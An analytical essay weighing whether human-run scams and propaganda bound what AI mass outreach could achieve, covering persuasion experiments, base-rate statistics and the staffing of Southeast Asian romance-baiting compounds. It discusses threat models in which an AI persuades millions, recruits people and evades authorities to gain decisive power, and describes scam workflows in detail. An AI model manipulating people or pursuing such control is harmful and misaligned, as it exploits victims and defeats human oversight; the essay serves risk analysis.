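# Whether human-run mass scams and propaganda bound what AI outreach could achieve

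## The argument and the reply

Mass outreach means contacting very many people to get some of them to believe, pay or do something. Charities, advertisers and political parties do it openly, while criminal syndicates and some governments do it under false names. A syndicate may run romance-baiting scams, in which a stranger builds affection or friendship over weeks and then steers the victim into a fake investment. A government may run an influence operation, a covert, organised attempt to change what a public believes or does. Such campaigns already reach millions of people, yet no syndicate or propaganda office has come to dominate the world by running one.

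AI systems can now hold the kinds of conversation that human scammers and propagandists hold. Some people infer from the results of human-run scams and propaganda that an AI contacting millions of people would achieve about as much. Others think the comparison fails because an AI would not face the same limits.

### The arithmetic of compliance

Both sides start from one multiplication:

compliers = people contacted × compliance rate

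A complier is a person who does what the outreach asks, and the compliance rate is the share of people contacted who comply. If an AI talks with 10 million different people and one in 10,000 complies, the operator gains 1,000 compliers. A low rate alone is therefore not reassuring, because the number of compliers also depends on how many people the operator can reach.

The rate depends on what people are asked to do. Clicking a link takes a second, while committing a crime may send a person to prison for years, so a rate measured for one is no guide to the other. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 48% of the people who began by opposing a policy supported it after a chat with an AI. But these were survey participants who had agreed to talk, and they risked nothing by changing an answer. People change their views less outside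 the laboratory. The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* puts the share of Americans who switched party leaning between 2011 and 2017 at about 5%, after six years of campaigning by both parties.

Low rates already produce large numbers of cases in ordinary AI use. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated analysis of 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude to look for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That could still mean as many as 1,500 conversations in the sample, and ChatGPT alone had over 800 million weekly users. The study mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm itself, and its figure is not a compliance rate because nobody was asking these users for anything.

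If a conversation costs *c* and the compliance rate is *r*, each complier costs *c*/*r*. In a rough calculation about training data, *Risks from AI persuasion* budgets $20 an hour for people to hold ten-minute chats, or about $3.33 a chat. At that price, the 10 million conversations cost about $33 million, or about $33,000 for each of the 1,000 compliers. An operation that pays people to talk can afford this only if a complier is worth more than $33,000 to it, which rules out most of the requests it might want to make.

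### Decisive power

The dispute is about decisive power, meaning enough control to impose one's aims despite organised opposition, including from states. A group can do grave harm, make large profits or have influence without having this power. A syndicate that empties the savings of a hundred thousand people still has to hide from the police, and an influence operation that moves an election by a point cannot overrule a government that sets out to stop it.

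Much of the literature uses looser words. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". By that definition, any successful swindler has some power. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), a list of gaps in the argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity's existence, Katja Grace finds both "control" and "power" vague. This vagueness matters because a person can believe that AI outreach will never bring decisive power and still expect it to do great damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Persuasion Tools* takes roughly this position. It forecasts gradual progress in persuasion, with defences improving alongside, and a real but not massive decline in how well societies reason together. It also forecasts better scams and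 state propaganda, with more money and power for whoever controls the tools.

The number of people who comply doesn't settle what AI outreach could achieve either. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years. If one person in 10,000 complied, an AI would need a billion conversations to recruit that many, and the recruits would then have to keep working.

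### The bounding argument

The bounding argument is the inference that AI outreach can achieve little more than the largest human operations have achieved. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it runs:

1. Human operations already contact millions of people.
2. None of them has gained decisive power by doing so.
3. Whatever stopped them would also stop an AI.
4. So AI outreach can achieve little more than the human record.

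The first two premises are checkable claims about the past. Nearly all the disagreement is about premise 3, which treats scams and propaganda as the reference class for AI outreach, meaning the past cases used as a guide to the new one. Premise 3 also assumes that AI would not relax the binding constraint, which is the only limit that would improve the result if relaxed. For example, better persuasion earns a scam gang nothing if it already persuades more victims than its money launderers can serve, but an AI could multiply the gang's takings if it runs out of typists first. Knowing only that the gang never grew powerful doesn't tell us which limit held it back.

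The four lines are a reconstruction. Grace gives reasons to think that something like premise 3 might be true, as do Narayanan and Kapoor, but none of them draws conclusions about AI from scam gangs.

Grace's reason is headroom, the room for improvement above the human level at a given task. Tic-tac-toe has none, since a good human player already cannot lose. Forks have little, since they are already nearly as good as they can be. Weather forecasting may also have little, because weather is chaotic and more skill soon stops helping. If manipulating people resembles these tasks, a far more capable AI would be only slightly better at it than a good salesman. In Grace's sketch of such a world, people who see much better advertisements soon develop much better "immune responses" to them. The sketch assumes that headroom is small, but her own guess is that there is a lot of it, though she adds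 that this "isn't obvious".

Evolution gives a more specific reason to suspect that there is little room to improve on human persuasion. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that because humans have always tried to manipulate one another, natural selection should have favoured people who resisted manipulation. If so, there is unlikely to be an easy trick by which a stranger gets people to change important behaviour after a short talk. The argument is weaker for long relationships, which the essay treats as the likelier route to large effects.

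### The prediction about self-interest

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that machines far outperform humans at chess because speed matters there, and that in most areas it does not. Many real-world tasks also contain "irreducible error", meaning mistakes that nobody could avoid because the events are partly random, and humans already perform close to the limit at these tasks. One such task is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at it, particularly if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They "make the same prediction" for another such task, "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

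The words about self-interest matter to them. They complain that many persuasion tests ask subjects to give up little or nothing, such as a £20 bonus, which people often donate to charity unprompted. They say such tests do not necessarily show whether an AI could talk somebody into a dangerous act. They also admit that the prediction needs sharpening, because it is unclear how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as limited patience. This is a bigger concession than it looks, because romance-baiting scams depend largely on patience. The prediction limits the compliance rate but not the number of people contacted, so an AI could court a million people at once without contradicting it, as long as it persuaded each of them no better than a trained human would.

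Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is also not an argument from past cases. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025) quotes their objection to numerical estimates of AI risk, which is that there is "no useful reference class" for it. Using their prediction to support the bounding argument therefore adds a step that they might well reject.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid AI progress, replies that some error is surely irreducible but that nothing places the limit at the human level. Charismatic politicians far exceed the best talker in a village, and a villager who had never heard of them would have set the ceiling too low. "Why place the limit of possibility right at the limit of your observation?" the group asks. This is also a fair objection to premise 3, but it only removes a reason for believing in a ceiling near the human record.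 It does not show how far above that record the ceiling might be.

Experiments since then have undercut part of the reasoning but left the prediction open. Persuasion was one of the two areas where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected humans to be near the limit. Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with laypeople, elite debaters and professional canvassers in almost 19,000 text conversations. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters on a 100-point scale, and in the studies with laypeople and debaters, none of the 275 human persuaders did better than the AI. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. Much of the AI's advantage therefore came from its speed.

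The same researchers also tested behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, a conversation with the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The gap is large, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already set aside this kind of stake as too small, and the AI was compared with individuals rather than teams with tools. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

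*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the essay, goes further and calls the persuasion prediction "baseless" and already on its way to being false. It cites a 2025 study in which GPT-4, given personal details about its opponents, won most of its one-to-one debates with humans. It also cites several suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots, and a man who tried to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to an AI companion. The debate participants had nothing at stake. The other cases involve terrible acts against a person's own interest, but we can't calculate a compliance rate from them without knowing how many people were exposed to similar conversations, and nobody compared the chatbot with a trained human manipulator. I would not call the prediction false on this evidence.

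The claim that humans are near the limit looks shakier for forecasting. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) accepts people's reports that their AI forecasters beat prediction markets and the stock market by wide margins. If humans were not near the limit in forecasting, there is less reason to trust the same claim about persuasion.

### The reply

Grace's second objection is that the usual argument for AI catastrophe applies almost unchanged to corporations. Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare and can do far more than any single person, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Grace and Young (2024) repeat the point in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* and ask why corporations are not such a risk. Grace considers some possible explanations: corporations consist of humans, who can rein them in, or they are not smart enough, or not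 coherent enough. Those who fear AI and give one of these explanations must then show that AI differs in that respect.

Those who reject the bounding argument claim three such differences, in labour, tailoring and a common agenda. The difference in labour affects how many people can be contacted. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes human persuasion as "very bottlenecked on personalized interaction time", and Hackenburg and colleagues likewise say that a shortage of human workers has historically limited scams and disinformation. The median canvasser in their experiments had held about 10,000 conversations over their career, so the 10 million conversations in the example would take about a thousand such careers.

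Tailoring, which can affect the compliance rate, means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient, not just responding to what the recipient says. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay argues that some strategies work only after much trial and error on a particular kind of person, and that a system with records of millions of conversations could do the trials that no human has the time or data for.

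The same number of compliant people could achieve more under a common agenda, in which one plan assigns tasks to all of them, than under many operators who each pursue their own gain. A thousand victims split among a hundred rival gangs give each gang a modest income, whereas a thousand people working to one plan might form an organisation. This part of the reply is largely a reconstruction. Grace guesses that AI systems would coordinate better than humans, but she means coordination among AI systems, which is a different task from directing human recruits.

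If gains in reach and compliance rate are independent, they multiply, so ten times the reach and ten times the compliance rate would lead a hundred times as many people to comply. But if something else limits the results, such as banks blocking payments or platforms closing accounts, the same gains might add almost nothing.

A broader objection is that human campaigns are the wrong comparison for AI. *AI is Not Normal Technology* likens people who judge AI by earlier technologies to a man in Lucretius who thinks a small river is mighty because he has never seen a larger one. As it stands, this would count against any use of history. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* makes a more specific argument. It says people will mostly have good reason to trust what an AI tells them, so the usual picture of persuasion, a salesman working on a reluctant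 customer, doesn't fit. Sharma and colleagues found that some users already defer to Claude so much that they call it "Master" and ask its permission for basic decisions. A scammer starts as a stranger and needs weeks to gain a fraction of that trust.

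## What past failures can and cannot prove

The bounding argument uses a history of failure to predict what AI outreach could achieve. The record of human operations gives a base rate, which is the share of attempts that succeeded. For decisive power, that share is zero. The record also gives a maximum so far, which is whatever the largest operation took or changed. The argument's conclusion requires something much closer to a true ceiling, a result that nobody can exceed by any method, and that limit must hold for AI as well as for humans.

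People can easily mistake the highest value recorded so far for the highest possible. In 1928 the statistician Louis Dublin put the highest possible life expectancy below 65 years, although New Zealand's was already above 65, according to Our World in Data's *The rise of maximum life expectancy*. *Broken limits to life expectancy* (Oeppen and Vaupel, 2002) found that life expectancy in the best-performing country had risen by about three months a year for 160 years, while experts repeatedly claimed it was near its limit. On average, life expectancy passed each proposed limit within five years of its publication.

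But a long rise doesn't prove there is no limit. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* complained that Oeppen and Vaupel were "completely ignoring the biology". A later reassessment, *Will life expectancy increase indefinitely by three months every year?*, found that the pace of the rise had varied with the source of the gains, and that progress against heart disease raised life expectancy more slowly than earlier progress against infections.

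To locate a limit on what outreach could achieve, we need to know what causes it. For example, there might be evidence that only a tiny share of people will ever commit a crime for a stranger, whoever asks and however long they spend on it. The claim that evolution made humans hard to manipulate is at least a proposed cause, unlike the observation that nobody has succeeded yet.

### Choosing the past cases

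Even the base rate depends on which cases we count. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. An event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class we put it in. For example, a fifty-year-old who smokes and runs marathons has a different chance of reaching eighty if we count them as a smoker than if we count them as a runner.

Philosophers have usually seen the reference class problem as one for frequentists, who define probability by how often something happens in a class of cases. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that it also arises in some form for every other account of probability that is informative enough to guide action. He proposes treating all probabilities as conditional, such as the chance of reaching eighty given that someone smokes, or given that they run. The two figures then don't contradict each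 other, but Hájek concedes that we still don't know which one to act on.

AI outreach resembles at least five kinds of human activity, and each suggests a different forecast:

| Past cases | What AI outreach might share with them | What they would lead us to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Scams | Bulk contact with strangers under false names | Large takings, trouble with police and banks, no political power |
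| Advertising | Huge audiences and constant testing of messages | Small changes in what many people buy |
| Cults | Long, intense relationships with recruits | Few recruits, some of whom obey almost any order |
| Revolutions | The aim of taking power, with many recruits working towards it | Usually failure, occasionally control of a state |
| Intelligence services | Patient recruitment of people who have useful access | Few recruits, some of whom can do great damage |

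Which past cases are comparable to an AI contacting millions of people depends on what the operator wants and whom the AI approaches. An AI that sells fake investments belongs with the scams, while one that spends a year befriending officials has more in common with an intelligence service.

The choice of reference class can change a forecast enormously. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collected reference classes for artificial general intelligence that surpasses humans. Depending on how he combined and interpreted them, the starting probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the share of humanity's current resources that it would come to control ranged from 5% to 60%. Known extinction threats, such as asteroids, gave a weighted average risk of about 0.005% over fifty years. The fate of other species after a much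 more intelligent one appeared gave 6.7%, more than a thousand times as high.

Critics call this kind of dispute "reference-class tennis", because each side can keep responding with a class that suits it. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging, because some classes are more plausible than others, we can still learn from the spread of results, and we can see which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low figure. In his own exercise, worry about AI rises with the weight given to what humans did to animals. Confidence in the bound on outreach likewise depends on giving scams much more weight than revolutions.

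Narayanan and Kapoor are more sceptical. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they write that there is never a clearly correct class of past cases to compare with, so the choice comes down to the analyst's intuition. Their test for a comparison is how closely the process behind the past cases resembles the process behind the new one. Car insurers predict accidents well because next year's accidents happen in much the same way as last year's. By that test, human scams are a good guide to how much a gang would earn if it replaced its typists with AI but kept the same victims, banks and aims, and a poor guide to a campaign that recruits people to seize power.

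The way we sort cases can also hide successes. The philosopher Elliott Sober, quoted in *Elliot Sober's Objection to the Fine-Tuning Argument* (2013), imagines a net with ten-inch holes, which catches only fish longer than that even if the lake also holds shorter ones. The label "scam gang" can work similarly. When a group lies its way into government, people call it a party, a movement or a regime, so a list of scam gangs would contain no rulers even if mass deception sometimes led to power. A fair sample would have to select groups by how they started, regardless of how they ended.

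### What a run of failures rules out

Suppose that we could settle on a class, and that it held 500 independent attempts to gain decisive power, all of which failed. (The number is for illustration.) If each attempt had the same chance *p* of success, the chance that all *n* attempts would fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit on *p* by finding the value at which an unbroken run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

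(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very nearly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so:

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the success rate at 3/500, or 0.6%, after 500 failures and no successes. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons reporting operations without a single death. They apply it to series of more than 30 patients and warn that a complication nobody has seen may still happen.

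The upper limit is the highest rate compatible with the record, not a best guess. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists give to patients before a scan. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%. The old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The record was therefore compatible with the new agent causing serious reactions twelve times as often as the old one.

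Winkler and his co-authors then redid the calculation for someone who already expected the two agents to be about equally risky and thought it 95% likely that the new one's rate was below 0.75%. After the same 167 patients, that person's upper limit for the rate was only 0.11%. When an event has never happened, estimates of its rate depend heavily on what people believed before seeing the data. Someone who already thinks mass persuasion cannot bring power will therefore find 500 failures more reassuring than someone who doesn't.

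Even a low upper limit on the success rate per attempt is not very reassuring if attempts become cheap enough to repeat many times. At a success rate of 0.6%, another 500 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, and one may be enough. Someone who began by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely would, after 500 failures, put the chance of at least one success in the next 500 attempts at about 50%. Another common starting assumption, which gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%, leads to a chance of about 29%. These figures are for more attempts of the old kind, without any improvement from AI.

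### Why scams do not fit the rule

The rule of three holds only if the attempts are independent, and criminal operations often are not. Gangs may copy one another's scripts, use the same money launderers and pay the same officials for protection. Suppose the 500 gangs form ten groups, and the gangs in each group share so much that they succeed or fail together. We then have ten trials instead of 500, and the upper limit rises from 0.6% to 26%. Real gangs share less than that, so the right limit would lie between these two figures.

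The new case must also come from the same population as the old ones. A trial of a contrast agent at one dose is weak evidence about a dose a thousand times as high. An AI that holds a million conversations at once may differ as much from a gang with a hundred typists, or it may run into the same obstacles that a slightly larger gang would. We cannot use the rule to determine which, because it assumes that the new case is like the old ones.

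The most serious difficulty is motive. Patients who never received the contrast agent provide no evidence about its side effects, however many there are. Similarly, a gang that never sought decisive power doesn't count as a failed attempt to gain it. If only five of the 500 gangs had sought power, the upper limit would be 45%, and if none had, the record would set no limit.

Most scammers want money, and taking over a country is an impractical way to get it. Grace illustrates the general point with her own wish for a good romance. Ruling the universe might help, but it would be so expensive and difficult that the idea is laughable as a step towards a relationship. She uses this example to question whether AI systems would seek total control, but it applies more directly to a gang boss who wants a comfortable, quiet life.

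A short calculation shows how much the motive matters. The numbers are illustrative. Suppose that 500 operators have been active and that one of three explanations is true, each equally likely at the start:

- There is a ceiling, so nobody could have gained decisive power by mass outreach.
- There is no ceiling, all 500 operators sought power, and each had a 1% chance.
- There is no ceiling, but only two operators sought power, each with a 1% chance.

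We then learn that none of the 500 gained power. To apply Bayes' rule, we multiply each explanation's starting probability by the chance of this outcome if that explanation is true, then rescale the results to add up to 100%.

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance that nobody gains power | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 33.3% | 100% | 50.3% |
| No ceiling, all 500 tried | 33.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
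| No ceiling, two tried | 33.3% | 98% | 49.3% |

The failures almost rule out the idea that 500 operators made serious attempts with a reasonable chance of success. They barely help distinguish a ceiling on what such operations can achieve from a lack of trying, since either would produce the same uneventful history. The probability of a ceiling rises from a third to a half, but only because the first explanation has been nearly ruled out. To distinguish the remaining two, we would need to know what the operators wanted and what happened to those who wanted power.

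One reasonable reply to the motive objection is that power helps people make money, since a gang that controlled the police and the courts could steal without interference. If decisive power had been easy to get, some greedy operators would probably have taken it, so their failure to try suggests that they thought it hopeless or too dangerous. This is evidence, but it is about operators who had to pay human staff and could go to prison. The motive objection is also weaker for propaganda, because governments run influence operations for political ends. Even so, a government that tries to tilt a foreign election usually wants a friendlier neighbour, which is a much smaller aim than controlling that country.

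### What stopped them

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what limited the human operations. Perhaps only a few people will ever do what the operators ask. The operators may also have lacked staff, skill or money. Or they may have been held back by police, banks, rival groups and a public that learned to recognise the trick.

Limits that come from the targets should carry over best to an AI, because it would contact the same people. If nine in ten people would never send money to a stranger, they would refuse an AI stranger too. But past operations show only how people respond to the methods humans have used. Someone who rejects an investment pitch may still give in after a year of companionship, and someone who distrusts every stranger may trust the AI assistant that helps with their work. The share of people who resisted past scams is therefore an uncertain guide to the share who would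 resist every approach.

Limits that came from the human operators are the least applicable to AI. A gang's need to recruit, house and supervise typists is no evidence about the limits of software that can run in many copies. An AI operator would still be limited by its need for computing power, accounts on other companies' platforms and some way to receive money, but those limits could be very different from a gang's. If staff shortages were what held scams back, the most that human-run scams have achieved mostly reflects the price of labour.

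An AI would also face opposition, but this limit can change because it depends on the relative skill of the two sides. Grace expects plenty of headroom in competitive tasks, where extra skill keeps helping because the aim is to be better than the opponent. A much more capable AI could therefore beat humans. If every side improves, though, nobody ends up with more than before. Grace gives the example of incredible virtual prosecutors facing incredible virtual defence lawyers.

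Economists often model contests with a formula in which an attacker who puts in effort *a* against a defender's effort *d* wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *d*). An attacker with 1 unit of effort against a defender's 9 wins 10% of the time. If AI multiplies the attacker's effort by ten and the defender's effort stays the same, the probability rises to 10/19, or about 53%. If the defender's effort also grows tenfold, it returns to 10%. Even a century of 10% success rates would therefore reflect the balance of effort in that century, not a fixed limit on what attackers can achieve.

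How far the balance moves depends on who gets the new tools and how soon. Grace argues that an advanced AI should be compared with a human who has up-to-date AI tools, since people will not face it with equipment from ten years earlier. That favours the defenders if banks and police adopt such tools as quickly as the attackers do. If they are slower, the old limit will not hold for a period, and even a short period could be enough for attackers to gain something that is hard to take back.

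Opponents match their effort to the threat, which also supports the bounding argument. Scam gangs have mostly faced fraud investigators and bank compliance departments, while a group that openly sought decisive power would face armies and intelligence services. Past scams therefore probably met weaker opposition than an AI that sought control would, at least once people understood what it was doing. But this also means that if gangs ran out of staff while they were still a minor nuisance, the authorities have never been tested against a gang a hundred times as large.

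Premise 3 is most plausible if people's unwillingness to comply stopped the human operations. It is less plausible if opposition stopped them, and close to false if they ran out of labour.

### The case for the outside view

We should be wary of these distinctions because they make it easy to explain away any record of failure. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argue that decision makers strongly tend to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They call this the inside view, in which people forecast from plans and scenarios for the case at hand. People who take the outside view ignore those details and forecast from how similar cases turned out. Kahneman and Lovallo think the outside view is much more likely to give a realistic estimate when people use both methods with equal skill.

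*The outside view* retells Daniel Kahneman's best-known example, which comes from his own work on a school textbook. Each member of his team, including an expert on curricula, guessed that the book would take about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how other teams had done. About 40% had never finished, and the expert could not think of any that had finished in less than seven years. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The book took eight years, and nobody ever used it. The expert had known the statistics when he made his guess but had not thought to apply them to his own project.

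Planners have since turned the outside view into a routine method for public works. They use the cost overruns or errors in traffic forecasts from many completed projects to correct the forecast for a new one. *From Nobel Prize to project management* describes the method's first use in project management, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, and draws on 70 years of data on transport costs. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005.

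The story in which AI outreach leads to decisive power is the kind of scenario that Kahneman and Lovallo distrust. The AI must reach enough people, persuade them, keep them working, stay ahead of the authorities and turn all this into control. Even if each of these five steps had an 80% chance of success once the earlier ones had succeeded, the whole sequence would have only a 33% chance. People could have told a similar story about email, which made contacting strangers almost free, but no spammer has gained control of a country. The lack of conversation may explain why, but anyone who offers that explanation now is choosing it after seeing the result.

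The outside view's good reputation comes from textbooks, trams and other projects that had many close precedents and that everyone involved was trying to finish. Scam gangs are weaker evidence about bids for power because so few of them made one, but the base rate still has some value. Freitas-Groff notes that the best forecasters typically start from a base rate and then adjust it, and he recommends using reference classes to begin an argument, not to end one. For AI outreach, this means starting from a low probability of decisive power and raising it only for differences between AI and human operators that measurably affect whatever held the humans back. Kahneman's colleagues could have tested any belief that their team was special in the same way, because an expert in the room could compare it with other teams.

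## Industrial scams: scale, methods and yield

Southeast Asia's scam industry is the nearest human equivalent to an AI that talks with millions of strangers. Its workers hold long text conversations under false names, often from fortified compounds, and its bosses lose money when a method fails. If any human operation has come close to earning as much as mass outreach can, this industry is a likely candidate.

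### Losses and workforce

In *An Interconnected Criminal Ecosystem*, a threat assessment launched in July 2026, the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimates that online scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand between $88.3 billion and $114.1 billion in 2025, as UN News' *Forced online scams* (2026) reports. Most of the money went to investment fraud, according to the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026), and the estimate for 2023 was $18 billion to $37 billion.

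UNODC counts losses by where the victims live, so its total includes a victim in Seoul who lost money to a gang in another part of the world but leaves out victims in Europe and America. The United States alone reported losses of $10 billion in 2024 to operations based in Southeast Asia, according to UN News (2026).

The gangs also keep less than their victims lose, because banks and police stop some payments. *Cyber Scam Hubs and Human Trafficking* (Andriyanto, Fioroni and colleagues, 2026) describes a commodity firm that sent $42.3 million to a fake supplier. The authorities in Singapore and Timor-Leste stopped or recovered all but about $1 million. But *A Wicked Problem* (OHCHR, 2026), a report by the UN human rights office, cites a finding that only 22% of victims ever got any money back.

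The 2023 estimate covered victims in East and Southeast Asia only (UNODC, 2024), while the 2025 estimate also covered Australia and New Zealand. This addition can explain only a small part of the rise. The bottom of the 2025 range is $51 billion above the top of the 2023 range, and the two countries have about 33 million inhabitants. To account for that gap, they would have had to lose about $1,550 per inhabitant in one year, more than fifty times what Americans lost per head to gangs in the region.

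Losses could have grown by a factor of only 2.4, from $37 billion to $88.3 billion, since the true figures could lie anywhere in the two estimated ranges. News reports say that losses at least tripled, which is consistent with comparing the tops of the ranges (a factor of 3.1) or the bottoms (4.9).

Worldwide totals are much less certain. GI-TOC (2026), a research network that studies organised crime, cites estimates of more than $1 trillion from scams and fraud in 2024. TRENDS MENA reports that INTERPOL put financial fraud in 2025 at $442 billion. Fraud is unlikely to have halved in a year, so the estimates probably measure different things or rely on different guesses about unreported crimes.

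The best current figure for the workforce is about 300,000 people. OHCHR reports "at least 300,000" workers from 66 countries. The head of the UN's migration agency gave the same number in July 2026 (Shelton, 2026, *UN says online scam center trafficking is skyrocketing*), and UNICRI, a UN institute for crime research, was still using it in September (UNICRI, 2026).

This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number is at least two years old. OHCHR's sources include *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024), a report by the United States Institute of Peace (USIP). According to USAGM's *Southeast Asia scam centers swindle billions*, that report put the number of scammers at 305,000 in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos and half a million worldwide. It seems more likely that nobody has made a fresh count than that the workforce stayed the same size while losses more than doubled.

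Dividing the money by the number of workers gives a rough yield. On USIP's figures, the 305,000 workers took $39 billion a year, or about $128,000 each. The New Lines Institute's *Cybercrimes, Human Trafficking, and Cryptocurrency in Southeast Asia’s Special Economic Zones* gives $50 billion to $75 billion a year for at least 300,000 workers, or $167,000 to $250,000 each if there were exactly 300,000.

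Little of this goes to wages. At one Philippine compound that Andriyanto and colleagues describe, Filipinos and most foreigners earned about $409 a month for 12-hour days, and Chinese workers earned about $682. Other workers get nothing. A Thai victim had to bring in $9,500 a day to avoid fines, beatings or sale to another compound, according to UN Geneva's *UN report exposes torture, rape in Southeast Asia’s multi-billion-dollar scam centres* (2026). That quota is 14 to 27 times what the average worker brought in per day.

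### How a romance-baiting operation divides the work

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the staffing. The team interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025. Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of whom had been forced into the work by traffickers, and 30 had more senior or specialised jobs, such as team leader, compound manager or money launderer. The team found them through charities, survivor networks and contacts in the field, so people who had escaped are probably over-represented. The researchers also identified over 500 suspected sites across Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines.

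A compound often houses several scam companies. Its managers supply offices, dormitories and food, and arrange protection from local officials. When Philippine authorities raided the compound with the $409 wages, they were targeting seven separate operations and found 2,724 people.

Each company has divisions that specialise in particular scams. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar, with about 300 staff, using floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and staffing data that human resources employees confirmed. About 260 of them (87%) worked on first contact and trust-building, and the rest handled extraction, strategy, money laundering and technical systems. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to scam labour in general, but the detailed count comes from this single division.

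First contact, which the paper calls the "hook", costs little and is indiscriminate. Workers send texts that seem to have gone to a wrong number, or they write from dating and social media profiles, often set up with identities bought for $70 to $100. In the first few conversations they must learn the target's name, age, job, city, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely, keep expressing doubts or show no sign of warming to the worker.

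The gangs select targets so early because building trust, the "line", takes the most time, and hours spent on somebody who will never pay could have gone to somebody richer or lonelier. For weeks or months, workers send frequent personal messages and gradually present their invented character as a successful investor. One worker may manage dozens of conversations at once, and several may take turns playing the same character.

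Once the target trusts the character, the worker has to hand the conversation to a senior operator for extraction, the "sinker". Andriyanto and colleagues describe the same rule in a case from Bavet, a Cambodian border city, where seven captives from Myanmar had to pass each person they hooked to a foreigner on WhatsApp or Line. The senior operator steers the target to a fake investment platform. According to one worker, a copy of such a platform costs little more than $200. The target makes small gains and can withdraw them, so the platform looks genuine. The operator then presses for larger sums, and when the target tries to withdraw those, the platform shows invented fees or errors. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

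The handover lets a company operate with a small number of skilled persuaders and hundreds of workers who have a few weeks' training. Insiders consistently told Gressel and colleagues that the last stage was too important to leave to ordinary workers, because one mistake can waste weeks of preparation.

The share of targets who end up paying is hard to work out, but a raid on a much smaller operation gives some idea. In June 2025, Thai police arrested 13 people in Bangkok who had been selling fake bonds to Australians, according to Andriyanto and colleagues. In two months, 13 victims had sent about US$1.2 million, an average of about US$92,000 each, and Australian banks seized or froze about two-thirds of it. The gang had another 14,868 names on its list, including 1,800 people at some stage of being approved to invest. If the gang had contacted everyone on the list, 0.09% had paid by the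 day of the raid, and the share would have reached 12% if all the pending investors had paid. The true rate depends on how many of them would have backed out, which is unknown.

### Spam and the value of a bad opening

Untargeted spam needs no trust-building and very few staff. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured how well it sold products by infiltrating Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent junk email. They changed the links in messages passing through part of the network to lead to their own copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempts to buy but took no money.

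Over 26 days, almost 350 million pharmacy emails produced 10,522 visits to the site and 28 attempted purchases, or one for every 12.4 million emails. Mail servers accepted only about a quarter of the emails, so about one in 3 million accepted emails led to an attempted purchase. The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88, or less than $8 per million emails sent. Hiring a spammer cost a little under $80 per million emails, so anyone who paid that price would have lost money. The researchers suspected that Storm's owners were selling the drugs themselves. They had seen only about 1.5% of the network and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign might earn $3.5 million a year.

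A romance-baiting gang that takes $50,000 from one victim brings in as much as about 500 of these pharmacy orders, which would take about 6 billion emails at Storm's rate. Almost nobody responded to the emails, and those who did spent about $100 each, which helps explain why nearly free messages never made a spammer powerful. The comparison doesn't show that conversation persuades better, since buying pills and investing one's savings are very different requests.

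Sending an email costs almost nothing, but answering replies takes a scammer's time. Herley (2012), a researcher at Microsoft, used this difference to answer the question in his title, *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* In this scam, a stranger promises a share of a fortune in return for payments up front. The story is so notorious that most readers recognize it from the word "Nigeria". Herley argues that this helps the scammer, because people who would have become suspicious later never reply.

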